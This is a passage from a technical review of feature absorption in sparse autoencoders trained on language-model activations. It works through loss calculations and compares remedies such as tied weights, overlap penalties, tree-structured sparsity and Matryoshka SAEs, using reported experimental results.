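Chanin and colleagues regard absorption as a failure, for two reasons. First, anyone who labels the latent "starts with S" will make false predictions about some tokens. Second, the model uses the S direction in "short" to name its first letter, and a dictionary that includes this component in the latent for "short" obscures what the word has in common with "snake". On this view, the relevant evidence is recall on labelled examples and the results of interventions.

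In one intervention, they tried to change the letter that the model named by setting the old letter's latent to zero and the new letter's latent to its usual activation. In the best SAEs for layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but it worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting a latent to zero has no effect if it is already inactive, but the experiment did not test whether absorption was the cause.

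The ablation on "short" shows that the S component matters to the model. It does not show that the component should have its own latent, because both codes contain the component. A more accurate label for latent 1085, such as "short, including its first letter", would correct its description, but the label for latent 6510 would still need a list of exceptions.

### Absorption as a shorter description

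One possible defence is that the absorbed code is simply more concise. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activation vectors to someone who already has the decoder. Among SAEs with the same accuracy, they prefer the one that needs the fewest bits. For an SAE with D latents, L0 of them active and B bits for each activation, the message takes at most about

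L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Unlike an L0 penalty, description length doesn't reward ever larger and sparser dictionaries. A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs about 1,405 bits per token at B = 7, while sending the 768 raw entries at the same precision takes 5,376. An SAE with one latent for every possible 128-token input would have an L0 of 1, but it would need about 2,006 bits, 1,999 of them to identify the active latent. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them.)

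Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to two features that can each occur alone. Adding a third latent for the combination always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only if the features are strongly correlated. To test their approach, they trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had equal error. The sparsest SAE had latents that resembled whole digits, while the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that many digits share.

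We can do the same calculation for the nested pair in the running example. With fixed strengths, the message only has to say which latents fire. A latent that fires with probability q costs H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per input if we encode it on its own:

| Code | How to send it | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Each latent on its own: H(0.25) + H(0.05) | 1.098 |
| Absorbed | Each latent on its own: H(0.20) + H(0.05) | 1.008 |
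| Separate | Child's latent only if the parent's fires: H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.20) | 0.992 |

If we encode each latent independently, the absorbed code is shorter whenever the parent appears in less than half of the inputs. But if the code uses the fact that the child implies the parent, the separate code is even shorter, at 0.992 bits, which is the minimum for this data. The absorbed code could reach the same minimum by using the fact that its two latents never fire together. Description length therefore favours absorption only when the latents are encoded independently. Ayonrinde and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest SAEs in which a child's latent can fire only if its parent's does.

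They also require that a person can understand each latent without checking the others. Any linear decoder meets this requirement for what the latents write, because their contributions add up, but it is harder to meet for what the latents detect. In an absorbed code, a parent latent may be inactive because the parent concept is absent or because a child's latent is active in its place, and we have to check the other latents to find out which.

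### Absorption as a mismatch with human concepts

Zhang and colleagues question the labels people give to latents. They define a concept as a set of inputs, so the set on which a latent fires is a concept whether or not people have a word for it. Under this definition, an absorption rate measures how much a latent mismatches a human category. Only 5 per cent of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter had a latent that closely matched the letter. If the S latent never stood for exactly "starts with S", it is less clearly a mistake when it doesn't fire on some S tokens.

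On this view, the evidence is how well a description fits everything the latent fires on, so the test has to cover the whole vocabulary. A rule for the B latent scored 0.93 on a held-out sample of tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the full vocabulary.

The absorbed parent does badly by this standard, though. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents that often fire together and asked a language model to write a rule for the tokens that activated both. The rule fitted well for 31 per cent of the pairs, but for only 1 to 4 per cent when the tokens were those that activated one latent and not the other. An absorbed parent covers a set of this second kind, the letter's tokens minus those that other latents have taken over. In the SAE with about 79 absorbing latents per letter, it takes 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Even if a latent need not match a human category,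 the tokens left after so many exceptions are unlikely to form a natural concept of the model's own.

### Whether the data pick out one dictionary

A deeper objection is that there may be no correct dictionary to compare with. Peng and colleagues prove that there is one if activation vectors are sparse sums of well-separated directions and the features occur in every combination. Under these conditions, no other exact dictionary can use fewer active latents, and a smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many on some inputs.

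Nested features don't occur in every combination, and the directions are then no longer unique. For a parent of strength a and a child of strength b,

ap + bc = (a + μb)p + b(c − μp)

for any μ of zero or more. On the right, the parent's latent fires more strongly and the child's latent subtracts the excess. The data can't tell us which μ is correct, which is the same freedom that the wedge picture showed. But each latent still fires on exactly the inputs that contain its feature.

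Absorption corresponds to a negative μ. The parent's activation becomes a − δb, which would have to be negative whenever the child is strong enough relative to the parent. Peng and colleagues assume that such inputs occur, so absorption is not exact in their setting. They prove that if the family is common enough, a nearly optimal dictionary has latents that fire on the right inputs for the parent and each child. The data then determine when each latent should fire, but only partly determine its direction. A parent latent that fails to fire on some inputs containing the parent is therefore an error.

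This is consistent with the proof that sparsity penalties reward absorption. The theorem's setting has no sparsity penalty and allows as many active latents as there are active features, so an SAE gains nothing by activating fewer latents.

The theory predicts that a parent's latent lost as an SAE grows will return when the SAE is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For words starting with "a", they followed how often the best parent latent fired on four two-letter beginnings:

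| Latents | Budget k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, and each carried part of the "a" direction. In the last row, the parent had its own latent again. But the budget had grown along with the dictionary, and when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the larger budget, the dip disappeared. The budget therefore explains this case better than dictionary size does. The result also fits the sharp fall in absorption at higher L0 in Gemma 2 2B, and it helps explain why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, whose budgets did not necessarily grow with their width.

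Stability across SAEs is the other main evidence for the theory. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, which would be surprising if the data did little to determine the dictionary. Breaking the latents of smaller SAEs into parts gives weaker evidence, because this method assumes that the largest SAE's latents are the true features and so can't show that they are.

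A parent latent that starts firing on its children again supports the theory only if it is also precise. In the Gemma SAE with an L0 of 640, the parent's latent fired on nearly every child but had a precision of 0.16. For the "a" latent, Peng and colleagues measured F1, which falls when a latent fires on the wrong inputs, and F1 also recovered at the largest sizes. They have not yet tested the prediction on the internal layers of a language model, where Chanin and colleagues first found absorption.

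## Changing the penalty or tying the weights

Absorption happens when the objective rewards it and the SAE can represent the absorbed code. A remedy can therefore either increase the loss for the absorbed code or prevent the SAE from representing it. In both cases, we can use the two-feature calculation to predict the effect before training.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In the absorbed code, each latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. A tied SAE uses the same direction for both, so it can't represent this code. Early SAEs for language models often had tied weights, but this became less common after Bricken and colleagues stopped tying them.

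Suppose a tied SAE has the absorbed code's decoder directions, p and the joint direction. On p + c, the joint latent supplies the whole vector, but the parent's latent also has an activation of 1, so the output is 2p + c. No bias can turn off the parent's latent on p + c without also turning it off on p, because both inputs give it the same value.

More generally, we can tilt the child's latent towards p by an angle θ. Without biases, the expected squared error in the running example is then 0.3 sin²θ, which reaches 0.15 at the joint direction. The expected L1 also rises, from 0.30 to 0.46, so both parts of the loss now penalize absorption.

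Training results were consistent with this. *Broken Latents* reports that an SAE with tied weights recovered all four features in the nested four-feature experiment. It also recovered every direction in the version with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction error was no longer zero. Some error is hard to avoid in that version. When two features have a cosine of 0.1, the latent for one receives 0.1 whenever the other is active. A bias of −0.1 removes this interference but also lowers correct activations from 1 to 0.9, and a tied SAE with unit-norm directions can't lengthen its encoder vectors to compensate.

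Tying the weights also worked when the SAE had more latents than features. In the experiment with eight latents and four independent features, a tied SAE used one latent per feature, and the other four latents stopped firing. It still recovered the features when two of them were made children of a third.

Tying doesn't exclude every undesirable code, though. Without biases, a tied SAE can rebuild both p and p + c exactly only if its two directions are at right angles. The correct directions satisfy this, but so do p + c and p − c, scaled to length 1:

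| Tied directions | L1, parent alone | L1, both present | Expected L1, running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| p + c and p − c | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.35 |

The second pair has the lower L1 penalty when p₁₁ is more than 0.71 times p₁₀, that is, when the child is present in more than about 41 per cent of the parent's inputs. In this pair, one latent detects the parent and fires more strongly when the child is also present, the other detects the parent without the child, and neither represents the child itself. In the four-feature experiment, the child was present in only a fifth of the parent's inputs, so the correct code had the lower loss. Even above 41 per cent, rotating away from the correct code raises the penalty at first, so an SAE that reached the correct code would probably stay there.

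### When there are too few latents

Tying worked less well when the SAE had fewer latents than there were features. *Broken Latents* tested this with 20 orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with five latents. From the first feature to the last, strength fell from 20 to 1 and probability rose to 0.3, so features 4 to 8 contributed most to the squared error. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs recovered exactly those five.

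The experimenters then made features 5 and 7 children of feature 12, which had no latent of its own. The tied SAE mixed some of feature 12 into both children's latents. Each latent also acquired a negative amount of the other child, probably because the output would otherwise contain too much of feature 12 when both children were present.

This is hedging, and the two-feature model shows why tying can't stop it. If the SAE has a latent for c but none for p, its output on p + c lacks p, so the squared error is 1. Tilting the latent towards p by a small angle θ, in radians, reduces this error by about 2θ. It also slightly reduces the error on p alone. Tying the weights allows this tilt because the same tilt in the encoder and decoder reduces the error.

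Each mixed latent had four peaks in its histogram of activations, whereas a latent for a single planted feature of fixed strength has one. The mixed latent fired strongly when its child was present and weakly when feature 12 appeared without that child, and both levels shifted if the other child was also present.

*Broken Latents* used this pattern to design an additional loss. Each latent has a threshold, set at 0.7 times a running estimate of its maximum activation over the past 50 batches. When the latent fires below this threshold, the loss penalises any alignment between its decoder direction and the input. Weak activations in this experiment came from feature 12, so the loss removes feature 12 from the latent. The SAE trained normally for 50 million samples, then for another 50 million while the loss was phased in. It recovered features 4 to 8 cleanly.

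The new loss had a side effect in a harder version, where feature 6 was the parent of features 5 and 7. Feature 6 contributes the most squared error of the 20 features, so it should have a latent. A plain tied SAE used two latents for combinations of features 5, 6 and 7. With the new loss, the SAE had clean latents for features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, but none for feature 6. The same thing happened when the 20 features had only 19 dimensions. The labels would all be accurate, but this SAE could not be used to detect the parent when it appears alone.

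### Tied weights on language models

The same group trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still saw absorption or something like it. *Broken Latents* attributes this to a shortage of latents, which it predicts for any SAE for a language model.

The jump in JumpReLU may be another reason. A tied parent latent can't separate p from p + c if it points exactly along p, but tilting it slightly away from c gives the two inputs different values, and a threshold can then fall between them. The stronger the child, the smaller the tilt needed. Suppose the child is 8.3 times as strong as the parent, as the cosine for "short" suggested. A tilt of 5° reduces the parent latent's value from 1 to 0.27 on inputs with the child, but only from 1 to 0.996 on the parent alone, where it adds less than 0.01 to the squared error. A threshold of 0.6 separates the two cases even if the parent's strength varies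 by 20 per cent either way. Each additional child adds about the same error again, so tying would limit how many strong children a JumpReLU SAE can absorb, but it wouldn't prevent absorption altogether.

The loss on weak activations has not worked well on language models. *Broken Latents* suggests that the peaks overlap too much or that each latent mixes too many features. It also suggests that the highest peak may not belong to the feature that the latent should represent. Natural variation in a feature's strength can by itself make the loss push a latent away from its own feature. If the strength is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the maximum is 1.5 and the threshold is 1.05, so 55 per cent of the feature's true occurrences fall below the threshold. In a discussion below the post, a member of the group noted that concepts arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week, would produce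 several peaks without any parent or child.

Tying also makes reconstruction worse. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compared tied and untied SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. The tied SAEs had fewer dead latents (latents that never fire) but reconstructed the activations less accurately on both models.

### Softer constraints on the encoder

Brzozowski and Chung propose a weaker constraint that avoids this loss of accuracy. They require only that each latent's encoder and decoder directions have a dot product of 1. In their experiments, this almost eliminated dead latents, improved reconstruction and made separate training runs more alike.

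But the constraint doesn't exclude absorption. For the family of partly absorbed codes, the dot products are

(p − δc)·p = 1 and c·(c + δp) = 1,

so every code from separate to fully absorbed already satisfies it. Rescaling the decoder directions to length 1, and the encoder directions to match, changes nothing.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a complementary penalty on its top-level latents. It pushes the encoder direction of each latent to be at right angles to the decoder directions of the others, mainly to discourage duplicates, such as several latents for "dog". In the absorption family, these dot products are

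(p − δc)·(c + δp) = δ − δ = 0 and c·p = 0.

The penalty is therefore zero for every δ. The parent's encoder subtracts exactly enough of the child to cancel the parent direction in the child's decoder. Matching each encoder to its own decoder, or separating it from the other decoders, does not distinguish the two codes. To distinguish them, a penalty has to compare the decoder directions with one another.

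### Penalising overlap between decoder directions

With unit-norm decoders, the cosine between the parent's and child's decoder directions is δ/√(1 + δ²), which rises from 0 in the separate code to 0.71 in the absorbed code. A penalty of γ times the squared cosine adds

γδ² / (1 + δ²)

to the loss, or γ/2 at full absorption. In the L1 comparison, full absorption saved 0.586λp₁₁, so the penalty outweighs this saving if γ is greater than about 1.17λp₁₁.

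A little absorption still lowers the total loss. Near the separate code, absorption reduces the sparsity penalty in proportion to δ but increases the new penalty only in proportion to δ², so the best δ is about λp₁₁/(2γ) instead of zero. With λ = 0.02, p₁₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.25, the best δ is 0.002, which would be hard to notice.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to BatchTopK SAEs. Its penalty takes each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, squares it and averages the results over all latents. Comparing every pair would be slow in a large SAE, so the method randomly divides 65,536 latents into eight groups at each step and compares latents only within a group. A given parent and child therefore share a group on about one step in eight. Absorption was about a third higher with 64 groups than with 4, presumably because similar latents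 were compared less often.

Focusing on the closest latent, as *OrtSAE* does, is useful because an SAE has more latents than dimensions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead penalises the squares of all the overlaps in a TopK SAE. In a crowded dictionary, that total can fail to reflect severe redundancy. Suppose four latents of length 1 lie in a plane. If two point along p and two along c, the squared cosines of the six pairs add up to 2. If the four directions are 45° apart, the total is also 2. The *OrtSAE* penalty is 1 for the duplicated latents and 0.5 for the evenly spaced ones.

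At an L0 of 70 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the penalty cut the absorption rate by 65 per cent compared with BatchTopK, with only slightly worse reconstruction. A language model could describe the SAE's latents and predict when they fire as well as it could for BatchTopK's latents.

### Adding activation size to the penalty

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weights the overlap penalty by how active the latents are. For each latent and its closest neighbour, the penalty is the squared cosine (or zero, if the cosine is negative) multiplied by the sum of the two latents' sizes. A latent's size is the Euclidean norm of its activations across a batch, so latents that fire often and strongly receive a larger penalty for the same overlap.

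Jin and colleagues make their own comparison of the two codes, starting with the sizes alone. Up to a constant, a latent's size is the root mean square of its activations. In the running example, the two sizes add up to

√(p₁₀ + p₁₁(1 − δ)²) + √(p₁₁(1 + δ²)).

The next column of the table includes the squared cosine:

| δ | Sum of the two sizes | Sum × squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.724 | 0 |
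| 0.33 | 0.707 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.763 | 0.382 |

The sum is higher for full absorption than for the separate code, but it's lowest when the child's latent has taken over a third of the parent direction. This matches the condition in Jin and colleagues' proof, which guarantees a push back towards the separate code only when δ is above

1 / (1 + √(A/B)),

where A is the total squared strength of the parent on inputs without the child, and B is that of the child on inputs with both. In the running example, A/B is 4, so the condition fails below one third.

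Jin and colleagues examined 4,555 absorbing pairs in trained SAEs and found that 88.1 per cent met the condition. Most of the exceptions had little absorption. The median A/B was about 82, which puts the limit at a δ of 0.10. Their guarantee covers the sum of sizes, but the actual loss also contains the squared cosine. In the two-feature case, this factor makes the loss zero at the separate code and positive everywhere else, so the new term penalises even small amounts of absorption. The term is better understood as an overlap penalty that accounts for activation size than as a penalty on size.

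In larger SAEs, removing the squared cosine from the penalty reduced absorption slightly further, from 0.059 to 0.052, but the reconstructed activations preserved the language model's output much less well. Without the squared cosine, the penalty also applies to pairs of unrelated latents.

### How the overlap penalties performed

Both teams compared their SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must each reconstruct the input. The table shows absorption rates for SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, along with both teams' results for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B:

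| Source | Model and layer | L0 | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C²R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 70 | 0.220 | 0.095 | – | 0.015 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 20 | 70 | 0.148 | 0.070 | – | 0.022 |
| Jin and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 100 | 0.191 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
| Jin and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 100 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
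| Jin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 20 | 100 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 20 | 100 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Both penalties consistently reduced absorption, by about half or more in most comparisons. C²R had a lower absorption rate than OrtSAE in every direct comparison, but the difference is not clear at layer 12, where the rates are averages over five training runs and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (0.047 to 0.084 for C²R and 0.062 to 0.102 for OrtSAE). C²R also left fewer latents dead, 0.9 per cent compared with 4.6 per cent for OrtSAE.

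The Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption on every model except Qwen3-8B, where there was little absorption to remove. But they reconstructed activations less accurately. On Llama 3 8B, they explained 72 per cent of the variance, compared with 76 per cent for OrtSAE and 77 per cent for BatchTopK.

Jin and colleagues also varied the weight of their penalty. Absorption fell steadily from 0.193 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.059 at 5 and 0.043 at 10. The SAE preserved the language model's output about equally well up to a weight of 5, and less well at 10. We'd expect this pattern if the penalty counteracts the reward for absorption without making absorption impossible.

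### What an overlap penalty misses

An overlap penalty is small when the child is much stronger than the parent, as seems to be the case for "short", whose latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe. A penalty on the squared cosine would be 0.014 for such a pair, about 35 times smaller than the 0.5 for a pair of equal strengths, even though absorption saves more L1 in the unequal case. C²R takes activation size into account, which makes up for some of the difference, but at the running example's rates its penalty is still about 12 times smaller for the unequal pair.

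An overlap of 0.12 would be close to average even in OrtSAE, where the mean cosine between a latent and its closest neighbour was about 0.11 in layer 20 of both models. The Matryoshka SAEs averaged more overlap, about 0.15, yet had three to six times less absorption. So low overlap is weak evidence that an SAE has avoided absorption.

The penalty can also apply to a correct dictionary, because true features can overlap. If two features have a cosine of 0.5, the correct dictionary has a squared cosine of 0.25, half that of a fully absorbed pair of equal strength. The SAE can reduce this penalty by moving the two decoder directions further apart than the features are, but this either causes some reconstruction error or requires a second latent to correct the first. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

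Penalties on overlap are most likely to harm sibling features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes hierarchies in which features at different levels are at right angles but features at the same level may overlap, as "golden retriever" and "husky" plausibly do. If language models arrange concepts this way, a penalty on overlap should apply between parents and children but not between siblings. OrtSAE and C²R don't distinguish between these two kinds of pairs.

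Penalizing overlap between latents also doesn't help with the hedging in tied SAEs. In the experiment with five latents, the latents for features 5 and 7 both contained part of feature 12, which alone would have made them overlap. But each also contained a negative amount of the other's feature, which cancelled the overlap, and all five latents were at right angles to each other. An overlap penalty would have been zero even though two of the latents were wrong.

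### Penalties that follow a tree

A more direct approach is to make the sparsity penalty treat parents and children differently. Jenatton and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, developed such a penalty before SAEs were used to study language models. They arrange the latents in a tree, form a group from each latent and all its descendants, and add up the norms of the groups. For one parent and one child, the penalty is

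f_child + ‖(f_parent, f_child)‖,

where f_parent and f_child are the two activations. The child's activation appears in both terms and the parent's in only one. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) considers two norms for the groups, the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm, which is simply the larger of the two activations here.

With a unit-norm decoder, the activations on an input with both features are 1 − δ for the parent's latent and √(1 + δ²) for the child's. When both terms have equal weight, the penalties are:

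| δ | Plain L1 | Tree, Euclidean norm | Tree, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| 0.31 | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.34 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

On the parent alone, the penalty is 1 in every case, so the table determines which code is cheapest.

With the Euclidean norm, full absorption has a higher penalty than the separate code, but partial absorption has a lower one. The penalty is lowest, at about 2.30, near δ = 0.31. Increasing the weight on the child's own term would not eliminate the problem. As δ increases from 0, the child's activation hardly changes at first, while the parent's falls immediately, so a small step towards absorption always reduces the penalty.

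With the maximum norm, the penalty is 2√(1 + δ²), which is lowest at δ = 0. The parent's latent can now fire without increasing the penalty, provided its activation is no larger than the child's, so the separate code has the lowest penalty in the family.

This result depends on the child being at least as strong as the parent. If the parent has strength 1.5 and the child has strength 1, the separate code has a penalty of 2.5. Moving some of the parent direction into the child's latent lowers the larger activation, and the penalty falls to 2.17 at δ = 0.42. In the "short" example, the child was much stronger than the parent, so the maximum norm would favour the separate code.

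The SAE could also put the wrong latents in the tree's parent and child positions. With the maximum norm and equal strengths, the main alternatives are:

| Parent position | Child position | Penalty, parent alone | Penalty, both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | c | 1 | 2 |
| Joint direction | p | 2 | 1.41 |
| Joint direction | p − c | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second row is the absorbed code with its roles swapped. Its penalty is lower than the separate code's when inputs with the child are more than 1.71 times as common as inputs with the parent alone. The third row's penalty is always lower than the second's, and it is lower than the separate code's when that ratio is above 0.71. The third row uses the same directions as the alternative to the correct tied code and has the same threshold. Below 0.71, no exact code with two latents has a lower penalty than the separate code. In the running example,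 the ratio is 0.25, and the expected penalties are 0.30 for the separate code, 0.47 for the second row and 0.35 for the third.

A tree-structured penalty also needs a tree, and Jenatton and colleagues specified its shape in advance, then learned what each position would represent during training. On patches of natural images, the dictionary elements became organized within the tree and reconstructed the patches better. Their algorithm takes time roughly proportional to the number of dictionary elements and can handle millions of variables, so size alone need not prevent its use for SAEs. Chanin and colleagues named hierarchical sparse coding as a possible remedy for absorption, but hierarchical SAEs such as Cao and colleagues' *Tree SAE* (2026) have tended to build the tree into the architecture instead.

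Nobody knows the right tree for a language model, and a wrong one can penalise features too heavily. An unrelated feature in the child position has a penalty of 2 when it appears alone, twice its penalty under plain L1. Firing patterns don't reliably show the correct links, since Cao and colleagues found that one latent may fire only when another does even though their concepts are unrelated. Many concepts also have more than one parent, which a tree can't represent. "Short", for example, starts with S and is an adjective. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* notes that overlapping groups without a tree structure are harder to optimise, but that efficient methods exist for the maximum norm.

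## Training nested dictionaries

In an ordinary SAE, silencing the parent's latent doesn't harm reconstruction because the child's latent is always available to supply the parent direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues change this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2025). Their Matryoshka SAE orders its latents in a list and must reconstruct the input from the first few alone, then from a longer run that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the parent's latent comes early in the list, some of these reconstructions can't use the child's latent.

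### The loss

Each run of latents from the start of the list is a prefix. Let M be the set of prefix lengths, â_m the reconstruction from the first m latents and S_m the sparsity penalty on those latents. The loss is

L = Σ (‖a − â_m‖² + λ S_m), summed over all m in M.

The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same activation in every prefix that contains it. A BatchTopK version drops the penalty term and applies its limit on active latents to the full dictionary before computing any reconstructions.

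Most versions add a small auxiliary loss that revives dead latents by training them on the part of the input the SAE fails to reconstruct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs do better with a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix, especially at low L0. A short prefix leaves much more of the input unreconstructed than the full dictionary does, so a dead latent in an early prefix needs a different target.

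### What silence costs

Take the parent and child from the running example, and let the inner prefix contain only the parent's latent. The outer prefix contains both latents. On an input p + c, the two codes compare as follows:

| Code | Inner squared error | Outer squared error | Inner L1 | Outer L1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 3λ |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 2 + 1.41λ |

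The inner prefix can't represent the child, so even the separate code has an inner squared error of 1. When the parent's latent is inactive, the inner prefix outputs nothing and the error rises to 2, while the penalties fall by about 1.59λ. The codes have equal losses on the parent alone, so full absorption has a lower loss than the separate code only if λ is above 1/1.59, or about 0.63. The experiments with four and ten planted features used far smaller coefficients, 0.00003 and 0.03.

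With an L0 penalty in both prefixes, absorption saves 2λ on the same input, so the threshold is 0.5.

A small amount of absorption still lowers the loss under L1. If the child's latent carries a share δ of the parent direction, the inner error rises by δ², while the penalties fall by about 2λδ. The loss is lowest near δ = λ. At λ = 0.03, the child's latent would absorb about 3 per cent of the parent direction, whereas in an ordinary L1 SAE it would absorb all of it.

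### Where the protection is weaker

If the parent's latent doesn't fire on an example of the child concept, reconstruction gets worse only in prefixes that contain the parent's latent but not the child's. If both latents first appear in the same prefix, the incentive to absorb is the same as in an ordinary SAE. This can easily happen, since the shortest prefix in the main experiments of Bussmann and colleagues had 2,048 latents.

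Nabeshima had introduced the method in an earlier post, *matryoshka sparse autoencoders*, which used randomly chosen prefix lengths. Random lengths avoid fixed boundaries, but they rarely separate adjacent latents. Nabeshima suspected that this allows absorption when the child appears about as often as the parent does without it, because the two latents would then tend to be adjacent.

A fixed budget also makes the protection depend on the number of prefixes. Suppose silencing the parent's latent frees a slot for another feature of strength 1, whose latent appears only in the full dictionary. Using the freed slot then removes 1 from the total squared error. If one prefix contains the parent's latent without the child's, silencing the parent's latent adds 1, and the two effects cancel. If four prefixes do, it adds 4, so absorption raises the total error by 3. More prefixes should therefore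 reduce absorption, and Bussmann and colleagues found this on Gemma 2 2B. Three prefixes gave more absorption than five, and ten gave slightly less, although with ten the reconstructions preserved the language model's output much less well.

### Results on a planted tree and small stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on a tree of planted features. The SAEs had 20 latents, one per feature, and took 20-dimensional inputs. At each training step, the Matryoshka SAE used ten prefixes, with shorter lengths more likely and the full dictionary always included.

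An ordinary SAE learned the absorbed code, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed on when a child was active. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions closely matched the planted features, apart from small unwanted components of related features.

The next test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The corresponding latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. With 25,000 latents, an ordinary SAE had no general female latent, and the closest match fired only on variants of "she". A Matryoshka SAE of the same size had specific latents for Lily and Sue but also kept a general latent, whose activations correlated at 0.98 with the original latent's.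 Nabeshima still saw what looked like absorption in some Matryoshka latents, but less often than in ordinary SAEs.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For the larger test, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents and five prefixes on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It also needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three.

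The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well than BatchTopK, explaining 70 per cent of their variance compared with 72 per cent. At higher L0, replacing the language model's activations with either SAE's reconstructions worsened its predictions by about the same amount. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50 per cent longer to train.

Removing absorption inevitably loses some reconstruction accuracy at a fixed L0, because giving the parent and child concepts separate active latents leaves fewer for everything else. A Matryoshka dictionary's lower accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is a worse dictionary. In the TinyStories experiments, Nabeshima found that a Matryoshka SAE often reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size.

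Bussmann and colleagues also tried weighting each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it added, which gives the full dictionary more influence. The language model's predictions then degraded no more than with BatchTopK, but absorption increased. In another variant, they stopped the losses of longer prefixes from changing the latents in shorter ones. Absorption fell further at low L0, but other measures got worse.

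Matryoshka SAEs did not help on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where they represented the board state about as well as other SAEs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that the absorption results come mainly from first letters and from one language model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that latents within a prefix can still be redundant or combine several concepts.

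### A lone latent tilts towards the child

The main objection is to the assumption, in the calculation above, that a single latent in the inner prefix would align with the parent direction. A slightly different direction gives a lower error.

Let the latent's direction be at an angle θ from p towards c, with the same direction for encoder and decoder. Without biases or a penalty, the squared error is sin²θ on the parent alone and 1 − sin 2θ on both features. The expected error is

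p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ).

As with a tight budget, a small enough tilt always lowers the error. The minimum is where

tan 2θ = 2p₁₁ / p₁₀.

For rates of 0.05 and 0.20, the right-hand side is 0.5 and θ is about 13 degrees. The tilt lowers the expected error from 0.050 to 0.038, and the latent's child component is 0.24 times its parent component. This tilt is hedging, and reconstruction error causes it. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove it, because the latent already fires on every input that contains the child. At θ = 0, tilting still lowers the total loss for any λ below 2.

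*Feature Hedging* reports an experiment with the same two rates. The child's share of the single trained latent was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder, which agrees with the calculation. The paper also plots the loss against the latent's direction for other rates and finds a single minimum, always between the parent direction and the joint direction.

The tilt also explains why parent latents in a Matryoshka SAE tended to have slightly larger activations when a child was present, which Nabeshima noticed but could not explain. At a tilt of 13 degrees, the parent latent's activation is 0.97 when only the parent feature is present and 1.20 when both features are. The tilt may also explain why some planted latents contained small negative amounts of other features. If the parent latent adds a little of each child to the output, the latent for one child has to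 subtract the part that belongs to the others.

### Experiments with single latents

*Broken Latents* tested whether an SAE with only one latent would learn the parent cleanly. The parent was active in 30 per cent of inputs, and each of its two children was active in 40 per cent of those. A fourth, independent feature was active in 20 per cent of inputs. With or without tied weights, the latent learned a mixture of the parent and both children and left out the independent feature. The calculation for two children predicts that the latent will have a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the parent and 0.40 with each child.

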